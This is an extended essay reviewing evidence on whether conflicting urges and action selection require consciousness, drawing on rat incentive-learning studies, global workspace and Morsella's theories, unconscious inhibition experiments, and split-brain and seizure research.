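The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine have proposed a more limited role for experience, in which an animal learns what its goals are worth by feeling pleasure or displeasure. Their theory concerns goal-directed actions, which an animal performs because it knows what they lead to and wants the result. A rat pressing a lever that delivers food pellets may be acting this way, or it may be pressing out of habit because it has done so many times before.

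Psychologists can test whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or because it wants the food by making the food less attractive. They let the rat press the lever for a new food and then, with the lever out of reach, make the rat ill after it eats that food. Later they return the lever and count how often the rat presses it. They don't deliver any food during this test, so the rat can't learn from the results of pressing. A rat that presses because it wants the food should now press less. Rats with a lot of practice often carry on as before, as they should if they press out of habit.

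In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson found a complication. They briefly trained rats to press a lever for food, then made them ill once. When the rats were given the lever again, they pressed about as much as rats whose illness had come too late for them to connect it with the food. They pressed less only if they had tasted the food again between the illness and the test. The illness had changed how they would react to the food, but apparently not yet how much they wanted it.

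Dickinson had been through something similar. On a hot day in Sicily he enjoyed some watermelon, and that evening he drank too much wine and was sick. When he was next hot and thirsty, he went looking for watermelon again. He didn't discover that it now disgusted him until he tasted it.

The same thing happens with hunger. In 1992 Balleine trained rats to press a lever for pellets when they weren't hungry, and then deprived them of food. The hungry rats pressed harder only if they had previously eaten the pellets while hungry. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing hard after they were full, unless they had already tried the pellets on a full stomach. The rats had to learn how good the food was in each condition, which is why Balleine and Dickinson call the process incentive learning.

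They explain these results by proposing that the rat's mind has two systems. One regulates the body and produces reactions such as nausea. The other represents facts like "pressing the lever produces pellets" and uses them to choose actions, but it has no direct access to the state of the body. On their theory, conscious feeling is the interface between the two. When the rat tastes the food and feels sick, it learns from the feeling that the food is no longer worth working for.

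In 1995 they and a colleague, Claire Garner, tested whether nausea has this effect. Thirsty rats learned two actions, each of which produced a different drink, and later became ill after having both drinks. The rats then tasted each drink again, one after a dose of the anti-nausea drug ondansetron and the other without it. In the final test, without the drug, the rats worked harder for the drink they had tasted under ondansetron. Tasting that drink again hadn't been enough to put them off it without the sick reaction.

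This is good evidence that something has to carry information from the rat's bodily reactions to its goals. Retasting may not always be necessary. In 1992 the psychologist Robert Rescorla reported that a single illness could make rats work less for a food even if they hadn't tasted it again. But where retasting does matter, the drug experiment fits the interface theory well.

It doesn't show that the interface has to be felt. Imagine that the rat's brain stores a value of 8 for the new food. Illness changes the body's reaction to the taste, but the stored value stays at 8 until the taste triggers the new reaction. Then the value drops to 1, and the rat presses less. If a drug blocks the reaction, the value stays high. A rat that has never eaten the pellets while hungry has no stored value for that condition, so hunger alone doesn't make it work harder. A simple computer program could follow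 these rules and reproduce the main results without any feelings.

Dickinson and Balleine can point to human experience. People usually learn that they have gone off a food by feeling disgusted, and ondansetron makes them feel less sick. Rats are similar enough to us that they may well feel something too. This similarity is a sensible reason to suspect that rats feel the value signal, but the incentive-learning experiments don't add much to it.

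Some evidence suggests that people can react to value without feeling it. In 2005 the psychologists Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julie Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Among thirsty people, those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who had seen angry ones, but their reports of how they felt didn't change. A defender of the interface theory could reply that the drink was right in front of them, and that feeling may be necessary only for learning the value of something a person will later have to seek out, though nobody has shown this.

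Even if Dickinson and Balleine are right that feelings let a rat revise its goals, the rat could settle on an action without them. A rat that presses a lever out of habit doesn't have to know what the food is currently worth, but it still does one thing at a time, rather than using its legs and jaws for incompatible actions.

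## Do conflicting urges have to be conscious to be reconciled?

Merker's selection triangle is one version of the popular idea that consciousness brings together information the brain would otherwise process separately. *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”* (Poehlman, Jantz and Morsella, 2012) calls this idea the integration consensus and reviews the evidence for it. Swallowing by reflex involves far fewer brain regions than swallowing on purpose. In deep sleep, sounds activate only the primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive them. Anaesthetics seem to work partly by stopping distant parts of the brain from combining information.

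These findings link consciousness with widespread communication in the brain, but they don't show that consciousness integrates the information. The communication might be what makes information conscious, or consciousness and communication might both depend on something else that sleep and anaesthetics disrupt. Someone who swallows on purpose has also understood an instruction and chosen a moment to follow it, so she would probably use more of her brain even if consciousness contributed nothing.

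### How a global workspace works

Global workspace theory is the best-known form of the integration consensus. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later developed it into a theory about the brain. It starts from the observation that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising faces, keeping the body balanced and retrieving words. These processes are unconscious, and most can't send their results directly to most of the others.

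According to the theory, the brain gets round this limit by broadcasting some of the results:

1. The results of the specialised processes compete for access to a shared workspace.
2. Attention strengthens some of them and weakens others.
3. If one becomes strong enough, neurons with long fibres, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, start to excite each other and keep its signal going. Dehaene calls this sudden change ignition.
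4. Memory, planning, speech and movement can then all use the result.

Information is conscious, on this theory, when it is available in this way.

If the antelope hears a growl, it can turn its ears towards the sound by reflex. If the growl reaches the workspace, the antelope can also remember an earlier attack, look for its calf and set off for another waterhole. The workspace saves wiring, because hearing doesn't need a separate connection to every process that might use the sound. Redgrave and colleagues cited the same saving in favour of a central selector. This is a reason for an animal to have a hub, but it doesn't explain why the hub would be conscious.

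Dehaene's group has good evidence that something like ignition happens. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the second if it follows the first within about half a second. In 2004 Claire Sergent and Dehaene asked people to rate the second target's visibility on a continuous scale. Most ratings fell near one end or the other, as we would expect if the target either reached the workspace or didn't.

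Broadcast also seems to let people use the result of one process in another. In 2009 Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene asked people to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and then compare the answer with 5. When the digit appeared too briefly to be seen, people could still do each step separately better than chance, but they couldn't do one after the other.

This ability is different from settling a conflict. In workspace theory, information about the lion and the water competes for access to the workspace, not for control of the antelope's legs. Both could be broadcast in turn without the antelope settling whether to run. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige note that defenders of the theory explain broadcast by the flexibility it gives, rather than by a need to decide between actions. The basal ganglia might make that decision unconsciously, using better information from the workspace. Availability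 is also close to what Block calls access consciousness, so someone who thinks the antelope feels its thirst because it broadcasts information still has to explain why broadcast information is felt.

### Integration without awareness

People can also combine some information without broadcasting it. In 2014 Nathan Faivre, Liad Mudrik and two colleagues presented a written digit and a spoken digit together, both too faint or brief for people to notice. People then judged whether a written letter and a spoken letter matched, and their responses were affected by whether the hidden digits had matched. They had apparently compared the two digits without perceiving either. But the effect appeared only in people who had first practised with digits they could perceive.

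Mudrik, Faivre and Christof Koch reviewed experiments of this kind in the same year and concluded that people can integrate information without awareness, but mostly over short distances and times, in simple combinations, or after learning the combination consciously. Some of their evidence came from several experiments suggesting that people can register that an object doesn't belong in a scene without being aware of the scene. In 2018 Natalie Biderman and Mudrik repeated one of these experiments and found evidence against the effect.

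So it is hard to argue that all integration requires consciousness, though consciousness may allow people to integrate more information or combine it in new ways. That might help an antelope that has never met a lion at this waterhole. To claim that the antelope needs consciousness, we would have to say which kind of integration can't happen without it.

### Breath, pupils and syllables

In 2005, the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella claimed that consciousness is necessary when incompatible action plans compete for the same skeletal muscles, which move the limbs, face and chest. He called this supramodular interaction theory because the interaction takes place beyond the specialised modules that detect things like colour and motion.

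Morsella and his colleagues often use the example of a swimmer holding her breath. Most of the time she breathes without noticing, although breathing uses skeletal muscles. Under water, she can't help feeling both an urge to inhale and an urge not to. *The inevitable contrast*, an article on conscious and unconscious processes in action control, describes the experience as "tuggings and pullings."

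Other conflicts don't feel like this. The iris has one muscle that narrows the pupil and another that widens it, and both are smooth muscle, like the muscle in the gut and blood vessels. If a loud bang frightens someone in bright sunlight, the light tends to narrow her pupils and the fear tends to widen them. The size of her pupils depends on both, but she doesn't feel any struggle between them.

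People don't notice some conflicts in perception either. If someone watches a film of lips saying "ga" while a recording plays "ba", he may hear "da". This is the McGurk effect. His brain has combined conflicting information from his eyes and ears, but he is aware only of the resulting syllable.

Poehlman and colleagues also accept that people can respond to things unconsciously. Someone can press the correct one of two buttons in response to a cue she didn't see, and she can pull her hand away from something hot before she feels any pain. They think consciousness becomes necessary only when two such responses compete for the same muscles. Without it, they say, only one response can affect what the person does, as when an unconscious swimmer inhales underwater.

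On this theory, an unconscious antelope could still do one thing at a time, drinking or running depending on which urge gained control. But it couldn't let both urges shape the same action, for example by drinking in quick sips with its legs braced to bolt. Morsella's theory therefore gives us no reason to think that selecting single actions requires consciousness. At most, it supports the claim that system-level integration does.

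But two groups of neurons that inhibit each other already provide some integration, since they can make a drinking antelope wait for a stronger reason to run. Morsella could reply that the response systems in a human brain lack direct connections of this kind and have to interact through consciousness, but that claim would need anatomical evidence.

Some conflicts over skeletal muscles seem to be resolved without consciousness. Breathing and swallowing use some of the same throat muscles. When a sleeping person swallows, she briefly stops breathing, which helps keep saliva out of her lungs. A defender of the theory could reasonably say that one reflex has interrupted the other, so the two haven't influenced an action together. But the theory then depends heavily on the difference between one urge interrupting another and both influencing the same action.

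The swimmer example is also inconclusive. Someone who holds her breath until she faints will start breathing again, which could suggest that consciousness had been restraining the urge to breathe. But she probably also loses the intention to hold her breath when she faints. If so, the conflict ends because only the urge is left, and we can't tell whether the urge and the intention could have interacted unconsciously.

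### A field of options without a chooser

In 2015 Morsella and four colleagues expanded the theory into passive frame theory. They use "conscious field" for everything a person is conscious of at one moment, such as a pain, a smell and an urge to sneeze. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* (Heredia Cedillo, Lambert and Morsella, 2024) compares the field to a song mixed from separately recorded tracks. The listener hears the drums and the guitar together, though the drums don't change what the guitarist recorded.

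One conscious content usually can't alter another. A patient who knows that an injection will help her still feels the needle. The theory's defenders think this is useful, because an animal that could switch off pain or nausea at will would probably come to harm. They propose that the system controlling the skeletal muscles responds to the whole conscious field, so the patient's knowledge can keep her arm still even though it can't remove the pain. A content outside the field can still affect behaviour, but not in combination with others.

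The field is passive because it presents options without choosing between them. The swimmer feels both urges, but she isn't aware of the process that determines how long she will hold out. Poehlman and colleagues prefer "interaction" to "integration" partly because urges can come together without being resolved. So even on their view, an unconscious process reconciles the conflicting urges, and consciousness only makes them jointly available to that process.

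The control system, like the basal ganglia, only has to respond to different combinations of signals, without understanding them. It therefore doesn't need an audience like the one in Dennett's inner theatre, though it may sound as if the muscles fill that role.

Morsella's group has tested parts of this account by asking people not to think of something. *Insuppressible cognitions in the reflexive imagery task* (Yankulova, Moreno Zacher et al., 2022) describes a task in which people try not to name a picture in their heads. When they see a cat, they often think "cat" anyway. In a harder version, people tried not to turn words into Pig Latin, which moves the first sound of a word to the end and adds "ay". They did it anyway on about 40% of trials.

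Practice makes these thoughts harder to avoid. In an experiment that Heredia Cedillo and colleagues describe, people learned to associate made-up words with unfamiliar objects, then tried not to think of the words. They failed 52% of the time for words they had seen with an object sixty times, and 21% of the time for words they had seen with it ten or twenty times.

These results rely on people's reports of their own thoughts, but they have some independent support. In one version, people also had to judge whether the name that came to mind rhymed with a word they were remembering. Yankulova and colleagues report that participants were right more than 80% of the time, which would be difficult unless they had really thought of the sound of the name. Although people couldn't stop themselves from thinking of the names, they could avoid saying them aloud.

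This is good evidence that thoughts can enter consciousness against a person's will and that having such a thought doesn't automatically make her act on it. It doesn't show that thoughts have to be conscious to influence an action together. To test that, researchers would have to compare conscious and unconscious versions of the same conflict.

The theory describes what the conscious field does but leaves open how brains or anything else could implement it. Poehlman and colleagues write that scientists have no idea how experience could arise from any circumstances, real or hypothetical. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues compare conscious and unconscious processes only in the human brain, setting aside computers, plants and robots. They add that evolution can produce clumsy solutions quite unlike an engineer's. An engineer could presumably let several plans influence one motor by storing them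 in a shared memory, without making the machine feel anything. So the theory fits best with the weaker claim that consciousness is part of how evolution happened to build animals like us.

### Intending to do two things at once

*The Essence of Conscious Conflict* (2009), by Morsella, Jeremy Gray, Stephen Krieger and John Bargh, reported experiments designed to isolate the feeling of conflict. People held compatible or incompatible intentions, such as to move in one direction or in two opposite directions, and described what it felt like. Incompatible intentions affected their experience more strongly. The difference was equally strong for arm and finger movements, but the researchers found no such effect for a conflict involving smooth muscle.

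Three members of the team later repeated the procedure with 14 people in a brain scanner. The participants first did the Stroop task, which involves naming the colour of the ink a word is printed in. If the word "red" is in blue ink, people feel an urge to say "red". The participants practised noticing this urge, then looked for the same feeling while they held intentions to move a finger left or right. Again, incompatible intentions changed their experience more than compatible ones, even though they hadn't moved yet. According to Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, the brain areas linked with the effect included the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the body. The scans didn't clearly link the effect to the areas usually associated with control.

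The smooth-muscle comparison is the most important part of these experiments because, without it, the results would fit the simpler idea that any conflict is unpleasant. But the two conditions differ in more than the type of muscle. People can intend to move a finger and can feel it move, whereas they can't directly intend to widen a pupil and feel little when it widens. Perhaps people feel conflicts between intentions, whatever muscles those intentions would use.

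A bigger problem with using the experiments to show that conflict has to be conscious is that the researchers told people what to intend, so both intentions were conscious from the start. No condition used unconscious intentions, so the experiments couldn't test whether people would have handled those worse. People also only had to hold the intentions, not reconcile them. The experiments are evidence that conflicts between conscious intentions usually feel like something, which is compatible with the brain settling many other conflicts unconsciously.

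### Stopping at an invisible signal

To test whether people can resist a response unconsciously, researchers have used stop signals that people can't see. A shape can become invisible if it appears for a few hundredths of a second and another shape appears around it soon afterward. Simon van Gaal and his colleagues asked people to press a button quickly except when a particular shape appeared first. They left this "don't press" shape visible on some trials and hid it on others.

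The hidden shape occasionally stopped people from pressing, but more often it only slowed them down. Scalp recordings showed an early response at the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, and a later one nearer the front. Both occurred when the shape meant "don't press", but only the early one occurred in a control experiment where the shape had no meaning, so the brain had apparently registered the shape's meaning as well as its appearance. In a brain-imaging version that Bownds (2010) described on his neuroscience blog, greater slowing was associated with more activity in the areas involved in inhibition.

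A harder test is whether a hidden signal can stop a response that someone has already begun to prepare. *Dissociating consciousness from inhibitory control* (2009) reports experiments with such signals. In a later version, described in *Dissociable Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Conscious and Unconscious Control of Behavior*, van Gaal, Lamme and colleagues found that visible stop signals often stopped the response, while hidden ones rarely did but still slowed it. People stopped more often when they could see the signal, so the results also give some support to the idea that consciousness improves control.

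Damage to a small part of the brain can apparently remove one kind of unconscious inhibition. A hidden arrow pointing left can make a person start to prepare a left-hand response, which her brain suppresses before she makes it. In *Supplementary motor area activations in unconscious inhibition of voluntary action*, Boy, Husain and colleagues cite an earlier report of two patients who lacked this suppression. Both had tiny injuries near the top of the frontal lobes, in areas that help control body and eye movements. Two patients aren't many, but these cases suggest that the suppression depends on particular circuits and isn't just a side effect of seeing a confusing picture.

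A hidden signal may affect inhibition even when people haven't consciously learned a rule for responding to it. Hepler and Albarracin (2013) showed participants hidden words related to action or inaction during a similar pressing task. Participants had never been told to respond to these words, but the words still changed brain activity associated with inhibition. This is less direct evidence than if the words had made people stop a movement.

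### Can Morsella's theory survive hidden signals?

Defenders can point out that hidden signals are weak. Yankulova and colleagues say that this makes it hard to use them to study unconscious processes, most of which work with much stronger information. A strong unconscious urge might behave differently. But if weakness is the problem, it also explains why hidden signals seldom stop people completely, so defenders can't treat those failures as evidence that consciousness is necessary.

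They can also say that a hidden stop signal triggers a single learned response, just as a hidden cue to press a button does, and that their theory has always allowed for this. But the person is already preparing to press. Merrick, Godwin and colleagues (2014), in *The olfactory system as the gateway to the neural correlates of consciousness*, define an integrated action as one in which two plans, each able to produce behaviour alone, compete for the same skeletal muscles. Pressing and not pressing use the same finger. Hidden signals sometimes stop the response completely, so the plan to stop can succeed alone. When people press slowly, both plans seem to have affected one movement. Poehlman and colleagues themselves cite the psychologist B. F. Skinner's view that conflicted behaviour is slower and easier to disturb.

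Their best reply is that a person may fail to see a signal but still feel the urge it produces. She might notice herself hesitating without knowing why. Van Gaal's experiments tested whether people could see the signals, not whether they felt an urge to stop.

Experiments on a related effect suggest that this reply is plausible. After people deal with a conflict on one trial, a conflict on the next trial usually affects them less. Van Gaal, Lamme and Ridderinkhof (2010), in *Unconsciously Triggered Conflict Adaptation*, found that this also happened when a hidden stimulus caused the first conflict. But Desender, Van Opstal and Van den Bussche (2014), in *Feeling the Conflict*, used hidden stimuli and asked people whether they had experienced a conflict, and found that people adapted only after trials on which they said they had. When their reports didn't match the actual conflict, their error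 rates on the next trial followed the reports.

The two results may be compatible, because people in the 2010 experiment might have felt conflicts whose causes they couldn't see. In *Experience a conflict*, Abrahamse and Braem (2015) note that most researchers had assumed that the conflict between responses triggers the adaptation, so evidence that the feeling matters more was a serious challenge to the field.

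The adaptation result supports Morsella less than it first appears to, because adaptation happens on the next trial. By then the person has already responded to the earlier conflict, whether or not she felt it. Feeling a conflict might help her prepare for another one without having helped her settle the first. In the study by Desender and his colleagues, people also had to choose a response on trials where they said they hadn't experienced the conflict.

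Researchers could test Morsella's theory more directly by asking people, after each hidden stop signal, whether they had felt any urge to hold back. If only the people who felt an urge slowed down, that would strongly support the theory. If people slowed down just as much when they felt nothing, that would be strong evidence against it. Defenders could fairly object to any single experiment that people had missed or forgotten a faint urge. But if they always said this, or refused to call a slow response "integrated" because it was unconscious, no result could count against the theory.

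The theory is testable for now because its definition of an integrated action doesn't mention consciousness. Existing evidence suggests, though not decisively, that competing plans can affect one movement without consciousness. Consciousness might still make people much better at dealing with strong or unfamiliar conflicts.

### Why the largest trial couldn't help

Most theories of consciousness don't make predictions about competing actions. In October 2026 Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige published an audit of 12 theoretical accounts, in which they looked for predictions about ten things that researchers could measure. Ten of the accounts are about when a particular piece of information becomes conscious, and the other two are about how consciousness evolved. This is what the audit found for the ten:

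| Does the account predict that this affects or accompanies consciousness? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, on the auditors' interpretation | No effect, on the auditors' interpretation | No prediction found, or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of competing actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Incompatibility of those actions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| A particular pattern of activity in the cortex | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

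Supramodular interaction theory is the only account with explicit predictions about competing actions. The auditors interpret passive frame theory as predicting that neither the number of competing actions nor their incompatibility matters. That interpretation is debatable, because Heredia Cedillo and colleagues write that conflicts at the action-selection stage must affect the conscious field.

The audit has limitations, most of which its authors acknowledge. They selected the accounts themselves, and they included the two measures about competing actions partly because those measures matter to a theory of their own. When they repeated the exercise using 12 categories developed by other researchers, they found a position on each category in at least one account. Only the two authors classified the accounts, though they agreed on 115 of the 120 classifications before discussing them. The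 audit therefore doesn't show that the field has an unusual blind spot, but it does show that anyone who cites workspace theory as proof that conflicting urges have to be conscious is adding to the theory.

The experiments have a similar gap. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined 45 experiments relevant to these accounts. Thirty-two used emotionally neutral pictures or other visual stimuli, and only eight involved conflicts between movements. Seven of those concerned skeletal muscles, and the eighth, from Morsella's group, provided the comparison with muscles people can't control voluntarily.

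The largest test so far of workspace theory and integrated information theory also used visual stimuli. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported a trial with 256 participants. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance which results would support or contradict each theory. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes and watched for particular targets. The researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

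The results didn't fully match either theory's predictions. Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. It responded strongly at the start but not at the end, although other areas did respond at the end. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but not which face or object. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but the researchers didn't find this. Workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data.

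None of this shows whether an antelope has to feel both thirst and fear to act on both. The participants never had to choose between incompatible movements or resist one urge because of another. The amount of conflict never varied, so reanalysing the data can't show whether conflict makes a difference.

Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige propose an experiment in which 120 people would prepare three responses at once while faint faces appear on a screen. The responses would either use different parts of the body or compete for the same part. The researchers would measure whether participants become conscious of the faces, from brain activity and their own reports. If this depended on whether the responses compete, it would show that competition between actions influences what people notice. To find out whether people need consciousness to settle the competition, researchers would also have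 to compare how well people settle it when they feel the competing urges and when they don't.

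## What do divided brains and unconscious behaviour show?

Korsgaard's imaginary person, whose half-brains send contradictory orders to the limbs, has real counterparts. Since the late 1930s, surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to stop seizures spreading between them. These "split-brain" patients still mostly act as one person. If they nevertheless have two separate streams of experience, someone can act as one person without having unified experience. Sleepwalkers and people having certain seizures are a different case, because they may be acting with no experience at all.

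### Showing a word to half a brain

Early researchers could find hardly anything wrong with split-brain patients, who drove cars, held jobs and said they felt the same as before. Roger Sperry wanted to know what the corpus callosum was for, and began with cats and monkeys. *A little history goes a long way*, a history of consciousness research, describes how his group cut the corpus callosum and also the crossing between the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. They taught an animal a task with one eye covered, then covered the other eye instead. The animal usually had to learn the task again.

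In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients. Visual information from the left of a person's point of gaze goes to the right hemisphere, and vice versa, so experimenters can show a word to one hemisphere by flashing it on one side too briefly for the eyes to move. The left hemisphere usually controls speech, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand.

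*The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (Bayne, 2008) describes a typical experiment in which the word "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient says she saw only "ring", but with her left hand she may pick out a picture of a key, ignoring pictures of a ring and a key-ring.

A split-brain patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after seeing "Texas" on the left, but couldn't explain why. In another experiment, researchers flashed a digit on his left, and he found the answer by guessing aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower". He may have been two conscious agents playing a guessing game. But *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on both sides of the debate, suggests that he may have known the digit all along and needed help finding the word.

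### Pinto's challenge

*Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) reports tests on two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* (Jarrett, 2017) describes five experiments in which the patients located, identified or compared shapes and pictures on a screen.

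As in earlier studies, the patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could report that something had appeared, wherever it was on the screen, and were well above chance at indicating where it was, how it was tilted and what it was. Their performance didn't depend on whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words, and this was true even when they felt confident. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery had divided the patients' perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

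De Haan and colleagues describe a patient whose results are hard to reconcile with the textbook account. He matched pictures to each other better when they were on the left, and pictures to words better when they were on the right. If each hemisphere controlled its own hand, his performance should also have depended on which hand he used, but it didn't.

The confidence ratings are less persuasive. *Visual integration across fixation* reports later experiments with DDC, one of Pinto's patients. He was very poor at matching items on opposite sides, yet felt very confident about his answers. He could combine the items when the task forced him to work through them deliberately, one after the other. His confidence in a comparison therefore doesn't show that the two sides have shared the information needed to make it.

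### Does one hemisphere tip off the other?

In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) offer three other explanations of Pinto's results. The hemispheres might exchange information through deeper brain connections that the surgeons left intact. Each hemisphere might have some control over the hand on its own side. Or one hemisphere might make a tiny eye or face movement that the other detects, which researchers call cross-cueing.

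Patient LB could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but the larger the digit, the longer he took. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". His speaking hemisphere apparently got the answer from some kind of signal, though the researchers couldn't tell whether it came through his muscles or a deeper part of his brain.

Hand control can also give the false impression that the hemispheres share thoughts. A patient called JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, and his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the ideas. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never the food. Each hemisphere had probably used the hand in turn to draw its own word.

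These explanations make it harder to infer a single perceiver from coordinated answers, but they don't establish that there are two. Volz and colleagues think other experiments do show two. In one, patients found a target among other items about twice as fast when the items were divided between the two sides of the visual field. People with intact brains were no faster when the items were divided.

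Someone who carries out two searches at once doesn't have to have two separate experiences, though. De Haan and colleagues point out that when people with intact brains track several moving objects, each hemisphere independently tracks those on the opposite side of the visual field. The person still seems to see all the objects in one scene.

The two camps even describe the 2017 results differently. Volz and colleagues write that when the responding hemisphere hadn't seen the object, the patient could report where it was but not what it was. They would expect this pattern from cross-cueing, since a small eye movement can signal a position more easily than an object's identity. Pinto's group reports that the patients could identify objects regardless of how they responded.

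### A centimetre of fibres

New split-brain patients have become rare, but Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) assembled four for *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. They compared three people whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum with a man, BT, who still had about a centimetre of it at the back.

The three patients with complete cuts showed the classic pattern. A blindfolded woman called TJ used her thumb to show where someone had touched her on the same hand, and was right all 26 times. When she had to show the matching place on her other hand, she was right 4 times out of 30, no better than guessing. She insisted that she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, although she had located every touch on that hand.

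BT had no such trouble. He was right 10 times out of 10 whether he answered with the touched hand or the other one, and he could name objects he held in his left hand. The researchers had expected his remaining fibres to carry only visual information. Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, studied brain scans from the same group of patients and found that activity in BT's two hemispheres was coordinated much as it is in people with an intact corpus callosum.

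BT had almost six years to adapt after his operation before he took the tests, while the others had between six months and three years, which weakens the comparison. Patients also did very few trials on some tests. One of the three with complete cuts named 3 of 5 objects in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as chance performance, but with so few trials they could easily have missed a real ability.

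Bekir and colleagues say they found no evidence of the unified control that Pinto reported. Two of their patients couldn't say how many fingers they saw on the left, which conflicts with his findings about speech. But the researchers asked only for spoken answers, so the test couldn't show whether the patients would have done better with their left hands.

Fernandez (2025) announced the research for the University of California, Santa Barbara, in *New findings in split-brain science*. According to the headline, even minimal connections can "unify consciousness". The team's measurements of behaviour and brain activity are good evidence that a few fibres can be enough for the hemispheres to cooperate, but researchers disagree about whether those fibres also give a person one stream of experience.

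### How many streams, and how many agents?

The evidence permits at least three descriptions of a split-brain patient:

| Description | Streams of experience | Agents | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two streams sharing one agent | 2 | 1 | Unity of action doesn't reveal unity of consciousness |
| One stream with divided perception | 1 | 1 | The two kinds of unity go together, even when the hemispheres combine little of what they perceive |
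| Two agents coordinating through one body | 2 | 2 | Each agent may have a unified consciousness, but smooth behaviour doesn't show how many agents there are |

In *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971), Thomas Nagel considered several ways of assigning one or two minds to split-brain patients and rejected them all. He argued that the right hemisphere responds too intelligently to be mindless, but that the patient is too well integrated in ordinary life to be two people. It also seems arbitrary to say that a second mind appears when an experiment starts and vanishes when it ends. Nagel suggested that the patients have no whole number of minds, and that our idea of "a single subject of experience and action" may not fit the facts about brains.

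Tim Bayne is less pessimistic. He thinks the case for two streams is serious, because a patient with a single stream should experience "key" and "ring" together, and nothing she says or does suggests that she does. But he doesn't think that being able to use information in some ways and not others proves that consciousness is divided. Three-year-olds who have sorted cards by colour and are then asked to sort them by animal often keep sorting by colour, even while correctly saying what the new rule is. Few people would conclude that these children have two streams of experience.

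Bayne also argues that information doesn't divide neatly between the hemispheres. A patient called NG couldn't match a shape in her right hand with one she saw on the left, but she could match a shape in her left hand with one she saw on the right. Someone who believes in two streams of consciousness with no information passing between them has to explain how she made the second match.

Perhaps, then, the streams overlap. Suppose the patient has a headache while she sees "key" and "ring". On the philosopher Michael Lockwood's partial-unity model, she might experience the headache together with "key" and also together with "ring", without experiencing the two words together. The model fits the messy results well, but Bayne doubts that it makes sense. It seems to him that if two experiences are each unified with a third, they must be unified with each other.

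He prefers a "switch" model, on which consciousness moves between the hemispheres and the patient has one stream throughout. She would be conscious of "ring" while she speaks and of "key" while she points. In an older experiment that fits this model, patients saw a face made from halves of two different faces. They mostly went by the half on the right when naming the face, and by the half on the left when picking out a matching picture, whichever hand they used.

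The switch model has more trouble explaining an example from Nagel. A patient sees the word "pencil" on one side and "toothbrush" on the other, then reaches under a screen with both hands. Each hand searches for its own object and discards the other's. If consciousness is in only one hemisphere at a time, then either it switches extremely fast or one hand is searching sensibly without consciousness. The second possibility would count against the view that such a search requires experience.

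In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), Susan Hurley argued that unity depends on loops of cause and effect that can extend beyond the brain, through the body and its surroundings. On her view, the small movements that carry information between hemispheres might help unify a patient's experience, rather than serve as messages between two subjects. But the two friends carrying a sofa also influence each other through movement without sharing an experience. Hurley's view would need to explain why loops through a patient's face could unify experience when loops through a sofa don't.

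A deeper problem with nearly all the evidence is that it relies on intelligent control as the sign of consciousness. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that the right hemisphere could judge and match pictures so well without being conscious, and Bayne says something similar. That inference may be reasonable, but if researchers count streams of consciousness by counting centres of control, they can't then use the count to test whether control and consciousness go together.

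The same problem affects an experiment that de Haan and colleagues propose. They would ask a patient to choose one of four options and imagine something that stands for it, then use a scanner to read the choice separately from each hemisphere. If the hemispheres choose independently and favour no option, they should agree about a quarter of the time. A low rate of agreement would be strong evidence of two choosers, but it would be evidence of two streams of experience only if each chooser has to be conscious.

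### What people do during seizures

Cases of apparently unconscious behaviour avoid the problem of counting, since the question is whether there is any experience at all. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described three patients who continued what they were doing during epileptic seizures. One was a piano student who would pause briefly, then go on playing with considerable skill. Another sometimes had a seizure while walking home from work and continued through busy streets. He realised later that he had had a seizure only because he couldn't remember part of the journey. The third went on driving, but might discover afterwards that he had gone through red lights.

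These actions involved the whole body, and the walker must have adjusted to other people on the pavement. But each patient was continuing something he had practised many times. The driver went through red lights, which suggests that he could steer without taking in everything that should have made him stop. The philosopher John Searle concluded that consciousness gives people flexibility and creativity that they lack on autopilot.

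In 2010, Rachel Berman, Hal Blumenfeld and their colleagues studied children with absence seizures, which usually last a few seconds. The children watched a series of letters. In one task they pressed a button only for a particular letter, and in another they pressed it for every letter. Seizures disrupted the first task much more than the second. Apparently, people can keep repeating an action when they have mostly lost the ability to choose whether to perform it.

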